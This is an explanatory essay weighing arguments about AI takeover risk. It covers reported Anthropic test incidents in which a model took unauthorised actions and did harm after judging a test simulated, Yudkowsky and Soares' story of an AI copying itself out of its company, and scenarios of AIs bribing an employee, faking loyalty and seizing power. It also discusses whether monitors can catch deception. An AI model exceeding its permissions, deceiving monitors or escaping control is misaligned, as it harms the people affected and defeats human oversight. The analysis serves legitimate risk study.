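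Like many past disasters, these incidents had more than one cause. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four, but a more careful model would also have stopped. Isolation alone isn't enough, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. In a simulation based on the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

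### One system would be enough

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a single sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Steinhardt, begin with the fact that developers train AI instead of building it piece by piece, so a system's aims may differ from the ones its developers intended. They compare this to evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, then invented sweeteners that provide none.

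A superhuman AI would find almost any unusual aim easier to achieve with more resources, and without people who could switch it off or build a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how such an AI would win. A beginner playing a top chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. In their illustrative story, an AI secretly copies itself out of the company that built it, acquires money and gets people to work for it until it no longer needs them.

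They also think people would get only one chance. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a safety method that worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone. If they are right, we can learn little about AI from the causes of past wars and famines, because no past agent escaped so many limits at once.

The Anthropic incidents give this argument partial support. The company didn't get the behaviour it wanted, failed to predict it, and couldn't find a single root cause afterwards. But the models were pursuing the task they had been given, not some strange aim of their own. The newer models' lower rate of harmful behaviour also suggests training can help, though it doesn't prove the same training would work on a much more capable system, especially as whenever the newer models did harm, they had first described the test as simulated.

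### Checks, delays and defences

The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that people could use AI systems to check other AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he suggests that developers can prevent the systems from colluding by using ones with different training, knowledge and roles. If one system proposed something dangerous, the others would have no reason to hide it.

How well this works depends on whether the systems fail independently. If ten AI monitors each miss one dangerous action in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will miss the same action about once in ten million times. But if one kind of deception fools all the monitors at once 5 percent of the time, even a thousand of them can't bring the failure rate below 5 percent.

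Anthropic's evidence on monitoring is mixed. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Vaid found that cheating can also spread between AI agents working together.

Drexler's proposal works only if some of the systems report danger reliably and the most capable one isn't far enough ahead to deceive the rest. Yudkowsky has argued that very capable systems could instead make deals with one another that left people out. Two misaligned systems could also keep each other in check without protecting anyone else, as rival empires have done.

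Another reply is that action in the physical world takes time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new technologies spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to them. Even a system that thinks fast has to wait for experiments and construction. If a project takes people five years of thinking and five years of building, a system that thinks a hundred times as fast could finish the thinking in 18 days, but the whole project would still take just over five years.

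Even a misaligned system could be delayed, but delay helps only if people notice the problem and can respond. A system could behave well until people had built the factories and robots it needed. The length of the delay also depends on the capability gap, since a system good enough at hacking could take over existing machines and skip most of the building.

Defenders would have AI as well, and it should help them find security flaws, detect outbreaks and develop treatments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in 2025 that in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone, the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve.

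His reply requires defenders to have AI they can trust and to use it everywhere that matters. It works best when their systems are nearly as capable as the attacker's. In Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without the safeguards that protect its released products, as is normal in such tests, and 15 outside systems installed the malicious software.

All of these replies are strongest when many systems have similar abilities and most are trustworthy, and weakest against one system that is far ahead and whose developers wrongly believe it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the second case, and much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely one system is to get that far ahead. Today's close competition makes such a lead look unlikely in the near term, but the possible effects of automated research make it hard to rule out for long.

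### Who acts, and what made it possible

Close competition could also lead a company to release a dangerous system. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI agent would do the killing, but the remedy they propose is structural. They call for an international halt to developing superhuman AI, because if only one company stopped, the others would keep racing.

The taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, helps to separate the two questions. Its five categories run from unintentional killing to intentional killing by AI, and a case that fits more than one goes into the earliest. Suppose a government orders an AI to destroy an enemy's army and the AI goes on to kill everyone. Both meant to kill, but the case counts as killing by states. The rule prevents double counting but doesn't show which cause mattered more.

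Their example of killing by AI has causes of both kinds. AI does the final killing, but it gains much of its power through competition between companies and has a great deal of human help. Society allows the most capable systems to act freely only inside closed facilities, but companies run by those systems outperform their competitors, so people hand over more and more decisions. A less capable system that runs a social media service then bribes and frightens an employee into copying the code of a more capable one. The two systems take over the internet and many robots. A large minority of people side with them and help them win a war, and the machines kill the survivors once they no longer need human workers.

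Cases with the same kind of killer can have quite different causes:

| Case | Who acts | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| A company rushes out a poorly tested system to beat a rival, and the system seizes power | An AI | Competition between companies |
| A developer with no close rival ignores warnings, and its system seizes power | An AI | The developer's own choice |
| An army hurries to buy robots that obey the head of state, who uses them in a coup | One person | Rivalry between states |
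| A chief executive secretly makes a company's AI loyal to himself and uses it in a coup | One person | His control of the company |

One agent can also help another take power. Forethought describes people staging a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. A rivalry between states could start this whole sequence by leading the army to deploy the systems before anyone had tested them properly.

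In a race, preventing one takeover may do little to reduce the overall danger. Suppose companies release one new generation of AI each year for 25 years, and each generation has an independent 2 percent chance of seizing power. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 percent. Making a single generation perfectly safe would lower that chance only to 38 percent, while halving the risk from every generation would lower it to 22 percent. That halving could come from a better alignment method that all the companies used, or from a rule that made them all slow down and test more carefully.
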